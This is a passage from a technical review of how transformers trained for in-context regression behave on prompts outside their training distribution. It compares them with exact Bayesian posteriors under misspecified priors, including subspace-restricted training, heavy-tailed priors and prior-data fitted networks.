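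The failure also occurs with more input dimensions. Naim and colleagues' network for nonlinear functions of ten variables had a normalised error of 0.23 on ordinary prompts and 0.79 when they multiplied the targets by 10.

Simple methods look strong in low dimensions. On straight lines with σ = 10, averaging the labels of the three nearest examples gives a squared error of 4, compared with 73.5 for the 12-layer network. With 40 examples of a single variable, most queries have close neighbours, unlike in 20 dimensions.

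### Wider priors

Training on larger weights is the natural remedy. It works but has a drawback. Naim and colleagues trained networks on straight lines, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −a and a, then tested them on inputs between −1 and 1.

| Training range | Squared error, coefficients within ±1 | Squared error, coefficients within ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 27 |
| ±5 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
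| ±10 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| ±100 | 2,218 | 2,093 |

Training on coefficients in the range ±5 instead of ±1 cuts the error on large coefficients by a factor of 17, but raises the error on small ones a thousandfold. Widening the prior also moves the failure to larger coefficients without removing it. The network trained on ±5 has a normalised error of about 0.04 at twice its training range, close to the 0.02 that the network trained on ±1 has at twice its training range.

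Naim, Fouilhé and Asher had earlier found the same trade-off with Gaussian priors of standard deviation 10 and 100, and described it as a dilemma between generality and precision. A simple explanation is that the training loss averages squared errors over all prompts, so the largest labels dominate it. With a training range of ±10, the labels have a variance of about 1,100, and an error of 0.13 is about 0.01% of that. With a range of ±100, the error of 2,218 is about 0.02% of the training variance. Both networks are accurate relative to the labels they trained on, and more precision on small labels would barely reduce the loss.

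The effect of a wider prior also varies between networks, and the prior's width alone does not determine how well a network extrapolates. In tests by Naim, Fouilhé and Asher with inputs between −1 and 1 and σ = 10, replacing a Gaussian prior with a uniform one on [−5, 5] reduced the squared error of a six-layer network from 50 to 15, but that of a 12-layer network only from 74 to 64. The 12-layer network's error was 30 when the training coefficients came from an equal mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), which is narrower than the uniform prior.

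### Heavier tails

A prior can also include more large weights without having a larger variance. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compared Gaussian priors with Student-t priors of the same variance. The Student-t distribution has heavier tails because its density falls as a power of the distance from the centre instead of exponentially. They trained transformers on noisy linear regression with up to 64 examples and tested them on weight vectors from N(Δ, I), where Δ is a fixed displacement.

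When each training prompt had a new weight vector, the Gaussian prior gave the lowest error for small displacements and the heavier-tailed priors did better for large ones. The heavier-tailed priors lost this advantage when the training weights came from a small fixed set. This was expected, because the bound on the gap between training error and error on new tasks is worse for heavy tails and shrinks only as the number of training tasks grows. The same pattern for small and large displacements appeared when the task was to predict the next value of a random process that drifts back towards its mean.

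Azizian and Hasan explain the benefit through the Bayes predictor. They prove that, after T observations from a task θ, the posterior's average distance from θ is at most about

C × log(1/π(θ)) / T

where π(θ) is the prior density at θ and C is a constant. The distance here is a divergence between the data distributions that the tasks produce. For a single weight of 10, log(1/π) is 51 under N(0, 1) but only 9.7 under a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. For a weight of 2 the order reverses, with 2.9 for the Gaussian and 3.7 for the Student-t. If the prior density at the true task is zero, a refined version of the theorem leaves an error that does not vanish, as with the finite mixture.

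This is an upper bound, and for linear regression it overstates the error caused by a Gaussian prior. With unit noise and 64 examples of typical size, ridge regression under N(0, 1) shrinks a single weight by 1/65, whether the weight is 1 or 10. This shrinkage causes a squared error of about 0.02% of the squared weight. The Bayes predictor for the Gaussian prior is therefore nearly right, and a trained network that does much worse is failing to approximate it.

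Heavy tails may therefore help in regression mostly because training includes large weights, and less because the posterior is better. Comparing each network with the exact Bayes predictor for its own prior, on the same displaced prompts, would separate the two causes.

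## Training confined to a subspace

Large weights are rare under a Gaussian prior, but they still point in directions that training covers. Hill and colleagues removed half of the directions from training. Their networks failed on prompts that used the missing directions, and they conclude in their paper's title that transformers don't learn least squares in context. Whether the failure supports that conclusion depends on what the networks could have learned about those directions from the training prompts.

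### Removing half of the directions

The regression problems have 20 dimensions and up to 40 noiseless examples. Hill and colleagues choose a random 10-dimensional subspace A. Its orthogonal complement B, the set of all vectors perpendicular to A, also has 10 dimensions. In the main experiment they project all training inputs onto A and draw the weights from N(0, I) as usual. In a separate experiment they project the weights onto A instead and leave the inputs unrestricted. A stays fixed throughout training, so training never covers the directions in B. Garg and colleagues also used a random subspace, but only at test time, and their training had covered all of its directions.

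On test inputs from A, the 12-layer network's error falls at about the same rate as that of least squares until about ten examples. Least squares then becomes exact, while the network's error levels off several orders of magnitude higher. Least squares does just as well on inputs from B, but the network's error on them is far larger. The network also fails on inputs from the full space, which have one part inside the training subspace and one outside it. Training for up to three times as long made no appreciable difference, and a network trained with noisy labels also did poorly on B. The experiment with restricted weights gave nearly the same error curves.

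Hill and colleagues then blended the two kinds of input. They split a Gaussian vector into its parts a in A and b in B, and tested on ta + (1 − t)b, with t between 0 and 1. The error rose gradually as t fell from 1 to 0.

One would expect a gradual rise from a network that ran least squares on the familiar part of each input and ignored the rest. The ignored part would still affect the labels, and the fit would treat its contribution as noise. With 40 examples, the expected squared error of this method is about 13.4(1 − t)² for any t above zero. Hill and colleagues ran the method as a baseline and found that its errors differed from the network's, so the network is not simply running least squares on the projected inputs.

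An approximate version of that method remains possible. The blend changes the size of the inputs as well as their direction. At t = 1/2, each input is an ordinary full-space vector divided by two. Such rescaling affects trained networks but not least squares, so part of the difference from the baseline may come from the change in size.

### What the failure rules out

Applying the same rotation to every input in a prompt, including the query, does not change the prediction of least squares, ridge regression, or gradient descent started from zero. Any prompt with inputs in A can be rotated into one with inputs in B and the same labels. A network that solves the first prompt but fails on the second therefore cannot be running any algorithm with this symmetry, and to that extent the paper's title is right.

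The main experiment provides much less evidence about whether the network is a Bayesian predictor. The weight vector is the sum of a part in A and a part in B, and when every training input lies in A, the labels depend only on the part in A. A prior that differs from N(0, I) only in setting the part in B to zero would therefore generate exactly the same training prompts. For inputs from B, however, the best prediction is least squares under N(0, I) and zero under the other prior. A network could match the Bayes predictor on every training prompt and still make either prediction on B.

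The experiment with restricted weights is more informative because its unrestricted inputs reveal that the weights have no component in B. The Bayes predictor for this prior is restricted to weight vectors in A, so it is exact after ten examples. Minimum-norm least squares still has a normalised error of 0.5 after ten examples and needs 20 to become exact. Hill and colleagues trained networks on weight subspaces of different dimensions, including 5 and 15, and found that the error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the subspace. The networks had therefore learned which subspace the weights came from.

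A further measurement agrees with this. For a fixed set of examples, Hill and colleagues fitted a linear function to the network's predictions for many queries, which gives the weight vector that the network is implicitly using. The vector's component in A had an average length of 0.35, compared with 0.04 for its component in B. Hill and colleagues present this as evidence of dependence on the training distribution. The result is also close to what Bayes' rule requires, since the posterior mean under this prior has no component in B.

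The same rule gives bad predictions when the true weights lie in B. The labels are then unrelated to the part of each input in A, so the Bayes predictor fits noise. Its expected normalised error after k examples is 9/(9 − k) for k up to 8, which reaches 2.25 after five examples. These early failures are therefore correct under the training prior. From the 11th pair on, no weight vector in A fits the labels, so the predictor is undefined and later failures can't be judged correct or incorrect against it.

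Hill and colleagues' second argument for their title is the gap on familiar prompts, which they regard as a clear demonstration that transformers do not emulate least squares even in-distribution. But their ridge regression baseline shows the same kind of gap. With a penalty of 1, for example, ridge regression has a normalised error of about 0.0015 after 40 examples in ten dimensions, whereas only rounding limits the accuracy of least squares on noiseless data. The gap rules out an exact solver, but any approximate solver would show it too. It could come from the architecture or from the training, since a network may be able to express a precise algorithm that gradient descent never finds. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) sets out to separate these two causes.

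### The last layer on unfamiliar prompts

To find out what goes wrong inside the network, Hill and colleagues examined the vector it produces at each input position just before the readout, the final linear step that turns the vector into a prediction. A prompt with 40 examples and a query gives 41 such vectors. A singular value decomposition of these vectors gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the vectors' total size each accounts for.

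For prompts with inputs in A, two directions dominate, and they barely change from prompt to prompt. Hill and colleagues call these directions a spectral signature. For prompts from B or the full space, the sizes are spread over more directions, and the leading ones vary. A second network, trained on inputs from the full space, has its own signature on prompts from both A and B, so the difference comes from each network's training inputs.

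They used the signature to test for unfamiliar prompts. They pooled 20 familiar prompts to get reference directions, then measured how closely the two leading directions of other prompts matched them. They fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to the resulting pairs of numbers and checked whether new prompts fell inside its 95% region.

| Network | New prompts from A inside the region | Prompts from B inside the region |
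|---|---|---|
| Trained on inputs from A | 94% | 19% |
| Trained on the full space | 91% | 93% |

The test flags about four in five orthogonal prompts and wrongly flags about one in 18 familiar ones. The 19% figure is an average over 20 repetitions with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the detection rate varies considerably.

The signature is also closely related to the readout. On familiar prompts, the two leading directions account for 0.90 of the squared length of the readout vector, and the next eight for less than 0.01. On orthogonal prompts, the shares are 0.35 and 0.39. When Hill and colleagues removed everything outside the two reference directions from the final vectors, the predictions of the network trained on A had a mean squared change of 0.195. Since the labels have a variance of 10, the two directions carry about 98% of the prediction. The remaining 2% is probably still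 much larger than the network's error on long familiar prompts.

None of this shows that losing the signature causes the bad predictions. Removing the other directions is an intervention, but it tests only what the two directions contribute to the last linear step when they are present. Hill and colleagues did not restore the signature on an orthogonal prompt to see whether the prediction improved. An unfamiliar input could disturb an earlier layer, causing both the wrong prediction and the unusual final vector.

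They do report a significant correlation between the strength of the signature and the loss on individual prompts, but the calculation pools prompts from A and B. Prompts from A have a stronger signature and lower loss than prompts from B, so pooling them would produce a correlation even if signature strength and loss were unrelated within each group.

The signature might be a by-product of accurate prediction. In networks like that of Garg and colleagues, the final normalisation layer roughly fixes the length of this vector, so the network can change its output only by rotating the vector, which requires at least two dimensions. A network that computes one number well and discards everything else would therefore have a signature much like this one.

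Transformers can also predict well on new tasks while representing them differently from the training tasks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on finite sets of tasks, including noisy regression in six dimensions. They define a task vector as the average internal vector for a task after a long prompt, minus the average over all tasks. On prompts from the training tasks, the internal vectors were approximately weighted averages of the task vectors, with weights close to the posterior probabilities of the tasks. On new tasks, the networks used a subspace nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. This subspace appeared only when training included enough tasks, and the networks could then often solve new tasks.

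Yan and colleagues prove that, for sequences of discrete tokens, a network can predict accurately on a sufficiently varied family of new tasks only if its internal vectors move away from the task-vector subspace. In Hill and colleagues' setting, by contrast, leaving the familiar subspace accompanies failure. The two papers examine different layers, with Yan and colleagues concentrating on the middle of the network, but together they suggest that vectors outside the familiar subspace are a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar prompt than of a wrong answer.

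### Two subspaces instead of one

If missing directions cause the failure, adding them to training should remove it, even if no training task combines them with the original directions. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove this for a single layer of linear attention in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*. The inputs come from N(0, I), and only the weights are restricted. One model trains on weight vectors from a single r-dimensional subspace. Another trains on weight vectors that each come from one of two perpendicular r-dimensional subspaces, chosen with equal probability. A small variance ε in every direction keeps the distributions from being degenerate, and the theorems let ε go to zero.

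The test weights come from an r-dimensional subspace tilted by an angle θ from the first training subspace towards the second. It coincides with the first at 0° and the second at 90°. At any angle in between, the union prior gives its vectors zero density when ε is zero.

The proof follows from the form of the trained layer. As in the earlier analysis of linear attention, the layer multiplies the average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples by a fixed matrix. Here the matrix depends only on the covariance of the training weights. In a direction where those weights have variance v, it multiplies by

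1 / (1 + 1/n + (r + σ²)/(nv))

where n is the number of examples in a training prompt and σ² is the noise variance. For large n this factor approaches 1 if v is positive, but it is zero if v is zero. The layer thus learns to project onto the directions that the training weights occupy.

For the union, v is 1/2 throughout the 2r-dimensional joint span of the two subspaces. Every test subspace between the two lies inside this span, so the factor is the same at every θ. Training on the union therefore has the same effect on the layer as training on a single Gaussian on the joint span.

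The theorem guarantees an error below σ² + δ at every angle if the test prompts are at least as long as the training prompts and

n > (2(r + σ²) + 1)(r/δ − 1)

With r = 5 and no noise, prompts of 100 examples are enough to bring the normalised error below 0.1, but reaching 0.01 takes about 1,100 examples. The result extends to K perpendicular subspaces, with K in place of the 2.

A layer trained on one subspace projects onto that subspace, so it loses the part of the weights outside it. Its error on long prompts is r sin²θ + σ². Without noise, the normalised error is sin²θ, which is 0.25 at 30° and 1 at 90°.

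Kwon and colleagues found the same behaviour in six-layer GPT-2 models trained on 20-dimensional problems with r = 5. On long prompts, the model trained on the union had almost no error at any angle, and the error of the model trained on one subspace matched the formula. They also replaced weight vectors with cosine functions of three frequencies. A model trained on multiples of one function failed on mixtures of all three, while a model trained on multiples of each function, but not on mixtures, handled them.

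A Bayes predictor with an exact union prior would assume that the weights lie in one subspace or the other. With r = 5, it would identify the correct subspace at the sixth example and predict exactly from then on, whereas a fit in the joint span needs ten examples. If the weights lay between the subspaces, its prediction would be undefined from the sixth example on. The linear layer succeeds on such weights because it cannot represent this prior. The deep networks of Raventós and colleagues likewise did better on new tasks by departing from the Bayes predictor for their training prior.

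The GPT-2 experiments set ε to 10⁻⁵ instead of zero, which changes the comparison slightly. Every weight vector then has positive density, and 20 noiseless examples determine it exactly. The Bayes predictor would solve even the prompts on which the model trained on one subspace failed, so by the strict definition that failure is an approximation error. Avoiding it would barely reduce the training loss, because the 15 missing directions contribute only 0.00015 to an output variance of 5, or 0.003%. The order of the limits in the theorem matters for the same reason. If ε stays fixed while the prompts grow, the linear layer eventually handles every direction, but at these values it would need far more than 500,000 examples per prompt.

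In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) add a test outside the joint span of the training subspaces. If the span has q dimensions and the test subspace tilts out of it by θ, the error is q sin²θ + σ², however many subspaces were used in training. Their GPT-2 models approached this value on long prompts. With q = 10 in 20 dimensions and an angle of 90°, the test has the same geometry as the restricted-weights experiment of Hill and colleagues, and the formula gives a normalised error of 1. Training on several subspaces helps only by widening the span. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses an alignment measure for arbitrary weight covariances instead of an angle, and finds that it also predicts the errors of nonlinear transformers.

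Restricting the inputs affects the linear layer differently. Because the layer stores the inverse of the training covariance, it scales an input direction with training variance ε by 1/ε, and the error on test inputs with unit variance in that direction grows as 1/ε². When the training variance is zero, as in the experiments of Hill and colleagues, training never changes the layer's response to that direction. If the initial parameters are small, the layer then nearly ignores the direction, so a tiny training variance can lead to larger test errors than none.

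### Regions missing from training

Training on inputs that cover every direction is not always enough for a transformer to handle new prompts. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) studies one layer of softmax attention trained on inputs from a fixed list of K perpendicular unit vectors. The layer learns to give most of its attention to examples that match the query and copies their labels. For a new list of perpendicular vectors, the paper derives the layer's attention scores from the angles between the old and new vectors.

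If the new vectors are perpendicular to all the old ones, every score is zero. The layer then attends equally to all examples and predicts their average label whatever the query is, with a normalised error of 1 − 1/K. This can also happen when the new list spans exactly the same subspace as the old one. Adding the same amount to every score leaves softmax weights unchanged, so nothing in training pushes the layer to respond to the direction of the old vectors' mean. A query in that direction scores zero against every example. Small rotations of the list increase the error only slightly.

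That layer depends on repeated inputs, and Gaussian inputs do not repeat. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) provide closer evidence for deep regressors. They take ten-dimensional weight vectors of length 1 and train only on those within an angle φ of a fixed vector v. These vectors form a cap that covers half the sphere when φ is 90° and all of it when φ is 180°. They train ten-layer transformers on 12 caps, with φ from 15° to 180° and 50 examples per prompt, and test them on narrow bands at every angle from v.

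Without noise, networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and poorly outside it, although those trained on 45° or more generalised somewhat. From about 120°, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere, including the area around −v excluded from training. With a label noise variance of 0.25, this change occurred at about 135°. Classification and regression on small neural networks showed similar transitions, at angles that depended on the task.

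The span of the training weights cannot explain this, because even a 15° cap contains vectors that span all ten dimensions. The kind of linear-attention layer that Kwon and colleagues study also reverses its prediction when all the labels change sign, so it handles −v exactly as well as v. Deep networks lack this built-in symmetry. Training on a narrow cap also does little to teach it, because always using v as the weight vector already gives a normalised error of at most 0.07 at 15°.

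The threshold stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of dimensions or layers. The share of the sphere that training covers does not explain this threshold either. A 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and 94% in ten. In ten dimensions, a 105° cap covers 78% of the sphere but is still too narrow. There is no theory yet of why the angle matters.

Goddard and colleagues compare their networks with the Bayes predictor for the cap. They say this predictor can at best choose the closest vector in the cap, but a posterior mean can also lie inside the sphere, anywhere in the convex hull of the cap. It still cannot reach −v, and for a 120° cap its normalised error there is at least 0.25. Goddard and colleagues count a network as generalising when its error near −v is below 0.04, so networks that pass at this angle do better than the Bayes predictor could.

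The advantage reverses inside the cap, where networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares on short prompts because they use the fact that the weights are close to v. Networks trained on wide caps perform much like least squares, except that their error does not reach zero after ten examples. Wide coverage also requires many training tasks. In 480 further models, Goddard and colleagues varied both the cap and the number of distinct training vectors, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on few vectors from wide caps did not generalise even to new vectors inside the cap, while those trained on many vectors from narrow caps generalised inside it but not beyond.

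Goddard and colleagues say the failure that Hill and colleagues observed occurs because orthogonal weight vectors have zero inner product, which makes the test tasks completely dissimilar to the training tasks. This explanation fits the restricted-weights experiment, but in the main experiment only the inputs change between training and testing, while the weights keep the same distribution. The training inputs lacked some directions, which explains that result more directly.

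Varying the scale of the training inputs also helps a network handle scales it wasn't trained on. Hill and colleagues trained another network on full-space inputs multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, choosing a factor at random for each batch, and tested it at factors from 0.5 to 10. Its errors grew much less outside the training range than those of a network trained at a single scale, as one would expect if single-scale networks store the scale in their parameters.

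## Step functions and biased coins: Bayesian inference when no hypothesis fits

A trained network may predict badly on functions outside its prior because of the network or because of the prior itself. Even exact Bayesian inference makes errors when no hypothesis in the prior matches the data, so a fair test of the network must first measure those errors. Müller and colleagues calculated the exact posterior for biased coins and step functions and compared trained networks with it.

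Their networks are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), transformers trained on datasets simulated from a chosen prior so that they approximate its posterior predictions. The in-context regressors of the earlier sections nearly fit this description, but a PFN usually outputs a distribution for the label instead of a single number.

### Convergence to the closest hypothesis

The relevant measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the data come from a distribution p₀, the divergence from p₀ to a hypothesis p is

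D(p₀ ‖ p) = E[log p₀(y | x) − log p(y | x)]

where the average is over inputs and labels from p₀. It is zero if p gives the right label distribution for every input, and infinite if p rules out labels that actually occur.

Each new example adds log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) to the log odds of a hypothesis p against a rival q. On average this is D(p₀ ‖ q) − D(p₀ ‖ p), which is positive if p is closer than q to the true distribution p₀ in KL divergence. The odds in favour of the closer hypothesis therefore tend to grow exponentially with the number of examples, even if both hypotheses are wrong.

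*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) states the result as a theorem about classification. If the examples are independent draws from p₀, the posterior prediction converges with probability one to the prediction of p*, the hypothesis in the prior's support with the smallest divergence from p₀.

The theorem has two conditions. First, there must be exactly one closest hypothesis, and its divergence must be finite. Second, for every α between 0 and 1/2, it must be possible to cover the support with small sets whose prior probabilities, each raised to the power α, have a finite sum. A set is small if its diameter is at most 4(α²/2)^(1/α) in Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions. The second condition limits how thinly the prior can spread its probability over very different hypotheses. Any finite list of hypotheses meets it,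 because each hypothesis can be its own set.

The first condition excludes ties between hypotheses. If a coin is fair but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, each toss moves the log odds up or down by 0.41, and the posterior never settles on either. The condition also excludes noiseless priors in which no function matches the data, because every hypothesis then has infinite divergence.

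In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) had already proved a more general theorem that covers regression and bounds the speed of convergence. If the true function f₀ and each hypothesis f have the same Gaussian noise, with variance σ², the divergence from f₀ to f is E[(f₀(x) − f(x))²]/2σ². The closest hypothesis is then the one with the smallest mean squared error, which is why the posterior for a finite pool of weight vectors concentrates on the vector nearest the true one.

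Kleijn and van der Vaart's results imply that some misspecified priors, such as one that wrongly assumes Gaussian noise, can still eventually lead to the right regression function.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Müller and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a prior that contains only two coins, which land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.6 and are equally likely. The coin in the test is fair. The divergences per toss are

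D(0.5 ‖ 0.3) = ½ log(0.5/0.3) + ½ log(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087

D(0.5 ‖ 0.6) = ½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

The difference is about 0.067 per toss. After 100 tosses the expected log-likelihood ratio is 6.7, or odds of about 790 to 1 in favour of 0.6. The table shows the posterior for sequences with equal numbers of heads and tails.

| Tosses | Odds for 0.6 over 0.3 | Predicted probability of heads |
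|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.498 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 0.538 |
| 50 | 28 | 0.590 |
| 100 | 790 | 0.600 |

The prediction is almost perfect after ten tosses, but only because the posterior is still split between the two hypotheses and their weighted average happens to be close to 0.5. Further tosses remove that uncertainty and make the prediction worse. In the limit, the error is 0.1, twice what it was before the first toss.

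Most real sequences are not balanced, so the posterior can temporarily favour 0.3 instead. This happens when 100 tosses give 44 heads or fewer, which a fair coin does about 14% of the time. With 1,000 tosses, fewer than one run in 2,000 favours 0.3.

Giving a hypothesis a low prior probability has a very different effect from leaving it out. If the prior included the fair coin with probability 0.001, that hypothesis would become as probable as 0.6 after about 300 balanced tosses and would dominate as balanced tosses continued. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, likewise notes that the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, but that more data generally cannot correct a model that leaves out the truth.

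### When the posterior does not settle on the closest hypothesis

The posterior needs stronger conditions to converge when the prior is misspecified than when it is correct. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the usual condition, positive prior probability near the best hypothesis, is not enough.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that Bayesian inference can fail in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, about half of the examples lie exactly at (0, 0). The others have x uniform between −1 and 1 and a label that is Gaussian noise around zero. The prior covers polynomials up to degree 50, and the only thing wrong with it is its assumption that the noise is equally strong everywhere.

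The closest hypothesis is the constant function zero, which is also the true regression function and has substantial prior probability. Yet with more data, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree, and its predictions are poor. In a related test with Bayesian ridge regression, the posterior eventually reached the closest hypothesis, but only with far more data than a correct model would need.

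This happens because a posterior prediction is a mixture of hypotheses, and a mixture can behave unlike any of its members. Here the mixture assigns higher probability to the labels than the best single hypothesis does, but makes larger squared errors. Grünwald and van Ommen fix the problem by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, about 0.4 in this example, before applying Bayes' rule. They leave open how often real data cause such failures.

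Müller and colleagues give another example, which is less clear-cut than the coin. They fit a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth functions, to between 10 and 400 points from a step function. With few points, its 95% interval mostly covers the step, but with more points it becomes overconfident in a curve that is too smooth. Smooth functions can come arbitrarily close to a step in mean squared error, so this prior has no closest hypothesis and Nagler's first condition fails. The example therefore shows overconfidence near the jump but not convergence to one wrong function.

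### Smooth predictions from step functions

In their main step-function experiment, Müller and colleagues trained a PFN on functions that stay constant up to some position and then jump up by an amount between 0 and 2. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the labels have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, and each training prompt has between 1 and 100 examples. The set of functions is large but finite, so they could compute the exact posterior as a weighted sum.

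The network's predictions and those of the exact posterior are both smooth, even though every training function has a sharp jump or none. To see why, suppose the labels are close to 0 for x below 0.4 and close to 1 for x above 0.6, with no examples in between. The jump could be anywhere in the gap. If all positions are equally likely, the share of hypotheses whose jump lies below x rises steadily as x crosses the gap, so the posterior mean there is a straight line from 0 to 1.

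This smoothness comes from uncertainty about where the jump is, so it may disappear as examples accumulate. If the true function is y = x, the closest step functions jump from about 0.25 to about 0.75 halfway along the range. A posterior concentrated on them would leave a quarter of the line's variance unexplained, however many examples there were.

### A step up followed by a step down

Müller and colleagues then also allowed downward jumps and tested a function that steps up and then back down. No single hypothesis has this shape, but an equal mixture of two hypotheses does. For example, the function might be 0.5 over the middle third of the range and zero elsewhere. One hypothesis jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 where the function steps up, and the other falls from 0.5 to −0.5 where it steps down. The two cancel on both sides and are both 0.5 in the middle, so their average equals the function.

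The exact posterior does not use this mixture, because Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by its own fit to the data, regardless of how well the average fits. Both members of the ideal pair are wrong by 0.5 over two thirds of the range, which gives each a mean squared error of 0.167. A single step from 0 to 0.25 at the start of the bump has an error of 0.042. The posterior's prediction is therefore much flatter than the true function, and the network's prediction is similar.

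With a noise variance of 0.01, this difference amounts to 6.25 in log-likelihood per example, so each new example multiplies the odds against either member of the ideal pair by about 500 on average. More data therefore cannot help. A method that chose the weights to minimise the error of the average would find the bump easily.

For this bump, a step down from 0.25 to 0 at its end fits exactly as well as the step up at its start. An equal mixture of the two is 0.25 in the middle and 0.125 on either side, the same kind of flattened shape that Müller and colleagues observed.

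A network that flattens the bump is therefore approximating its target correctly. It would learn to predict bumps only if the prior included functions with two jumps.

### Where the network leaves the posterior

With the same prior, Müller and colleagues tested prompts whose examples formed separate lines, and moved the lines further apart to make the data less likely under that prior. The network stayed close to the exact posterior while the data were fairly likely, but as they became less likely, its predictions became more like those of a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the example closest to the query.

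The posterior is well defined for all of these prompts, so the departure from it is an approximation error. Müller and colleagues support the nearest-neighbour description with plots for a few datasets, but do not measure how closely the predictions match those of such a method.

Nearest-neighbour prediction works well in one dimension with up to 100 examples, since most queries have a close neighbour. It can be more accurate than the posterior when the prior is misspecified. On the bump above, a nearest-neighbour method with 100 examples would have a squared error only slightly above the noise variance of 0.01, well below the 0.042 of the best single step. A network may therefore predict better if it departs from the posterior.

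Some approximation errors also occur on common prompts. Müller and colleagues trained a PFN on coins whose probability of heads was 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, then gave it prompts containing only heads. Such prompts are fairly common, since about 9% of ten-toss sequences from this prior are all heads. The exact Bayesian probability of another head rises from 0.66 after one head to 0.91 after ten, but the network's prediction did not change with the number of heads. The architecture causes this error, because attention takes a weighted average of the examples, and the average of identical items is the same however many there are.

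The convergence theorem describes the exact posterior, and Nagler stresses that it does not apply to the trained network. He sees no reason to expect a PFN to behave like the posterior of any prior on datasets larger than those it was trained on. He proves that in a one-layer transformer, whatever its parameters, random variation between datasets affects the prediction less as the number of examples grows. The systematic error, or bias, is not guaranteed to shrink. For it to vanish on a rich class of problems, the prediction must eventually depend only on examples close to the query, but standard attention always gives some weight to distant ones.

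Nagler tested this on TabPFN, a PFN for classifying rows of tables that was trained on datasets of up to about 1,000 examples. On simulated data with five features, the variance kept falling in proportion to 1/n, while the bias fell until about 1,000 examples and then levelled off. When he kept only each query's nearest neighbours in the prompt, the bias continued to fall beyond that point, though the variance was slightly higher.

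### Disagreement between training runs

Networks trained from different random seeds may give different answers when the training data do not determine the right one. Müller and colleagues show this with 100 small feedforward networks, which are not transformers and do no in-context learning. Each network is trained on only two inputs, 0 and 1, which it must classify as class 0 and class 1. All of them learn this, but their predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 vary widely because those predictions do not affect the training loss.

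Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the networks agree much more closely. With this noise every input has positive density, and the exact probability of class 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−100(x − 0.5)))

It rises from below 1% at x = 0.45 to above 99% at x = 0.55. But positive density at the midpoint cannot be the whole explanation, because noise moves an input from 0 past 0.5 only about three times in ten million. The noise also gives the networks many examples around each of the two original points, which narrows the gap they have to fill.

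Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* that disagreement persists in modern PFNs for tables. They trained networks with the same design on separate simulated data and compared their predictions on real classification datasets. For one architecture, training on more than about 10,000 datasets reduced the share of test points on which two networks predicted different classes only from 9.1% to 7.6%. In a separate comparison, using six times as many parameters reduced it from 7.5% to 5.9%.

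Hülskamp and colleagues think the remaining disagreement comes from inputs that are rare under the prior and so have little effect on the training loss. They also found more disagreement on datasets outside the prior's support. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy, but it cannot remove an error that all the networks share.

To measure errors directly, they used a prior whose posterior they could approximate by extensive random sampling. The functions in this prior are small neural networks with random weights and four inputs. On ordinary prompts, the PFN's predictions were very close to the posterior. When they multiplied the inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3, the gap grew with the factor for all prompts of 64 or more examples. The posterior was still the right target, so the weakness on rescaled inputs also occurs outside linear regression.

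### Learning beyond the prior

*Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which argues for wider use of PFNs, contrasts the two kinds of failure. Exact Bayesian inference converges to a nearby but wrong hypothesis when the truth is missing from the prior. Neural networks can sometimes model distributions that are similar to their training distribution but outside it, yet they can also approximate the posterior badly inside the prior's support. The paper describes when and why each happens as an open question. It recommends broader priors that include more complex functions for PFNs that handle larger datasets.

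Hülskamp and colleagues give a formula that splits a PFN's excess loss, relative to an oracle that knows the true label distribution, into separate sources of error. One of these, which they call coverage error, is the average divergence from the true distributions to the closest hypotheses in the prior. It depends only on the prior and the test tasks, so changing the network does not affect it.

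Another part measures how much worse the network does than the closest hypothesis on tasks that the prior cannot generate. This part is negative when the network does better than any single hypothesis in its prior. The exact posterior can also do better on short prompts, as it does after ten balanced tosses of the fair coin, so a negative value does not prove that a network has departed from Bayes' rule. Under the conditions of the convergence theorem, the exact posterior loses this advantage with enough data. Hülskamp and colleagues have not yet measured these parts for real PFNs.

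### Priors that link inputs and labels

Many PFNs for tables have priors that generate data from structural causal models, which are random networks of causes and effects. Both the inputs and the label come from the same network, so the inputs depend on the labelling rule, which the standard regression setup draws independently. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that this dependence changes what the posterior converges to under misspecification.

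With linked priors, each hypothesis specifies both a distribution for the inputs and a rule for the labels. Its total divergence from the truth is the divergence for the inputs plus the divergence for the labels given the inputs. The posterior converges to the hypothesis with the smallest total, which may predict labels badly if it describes the inputs well.

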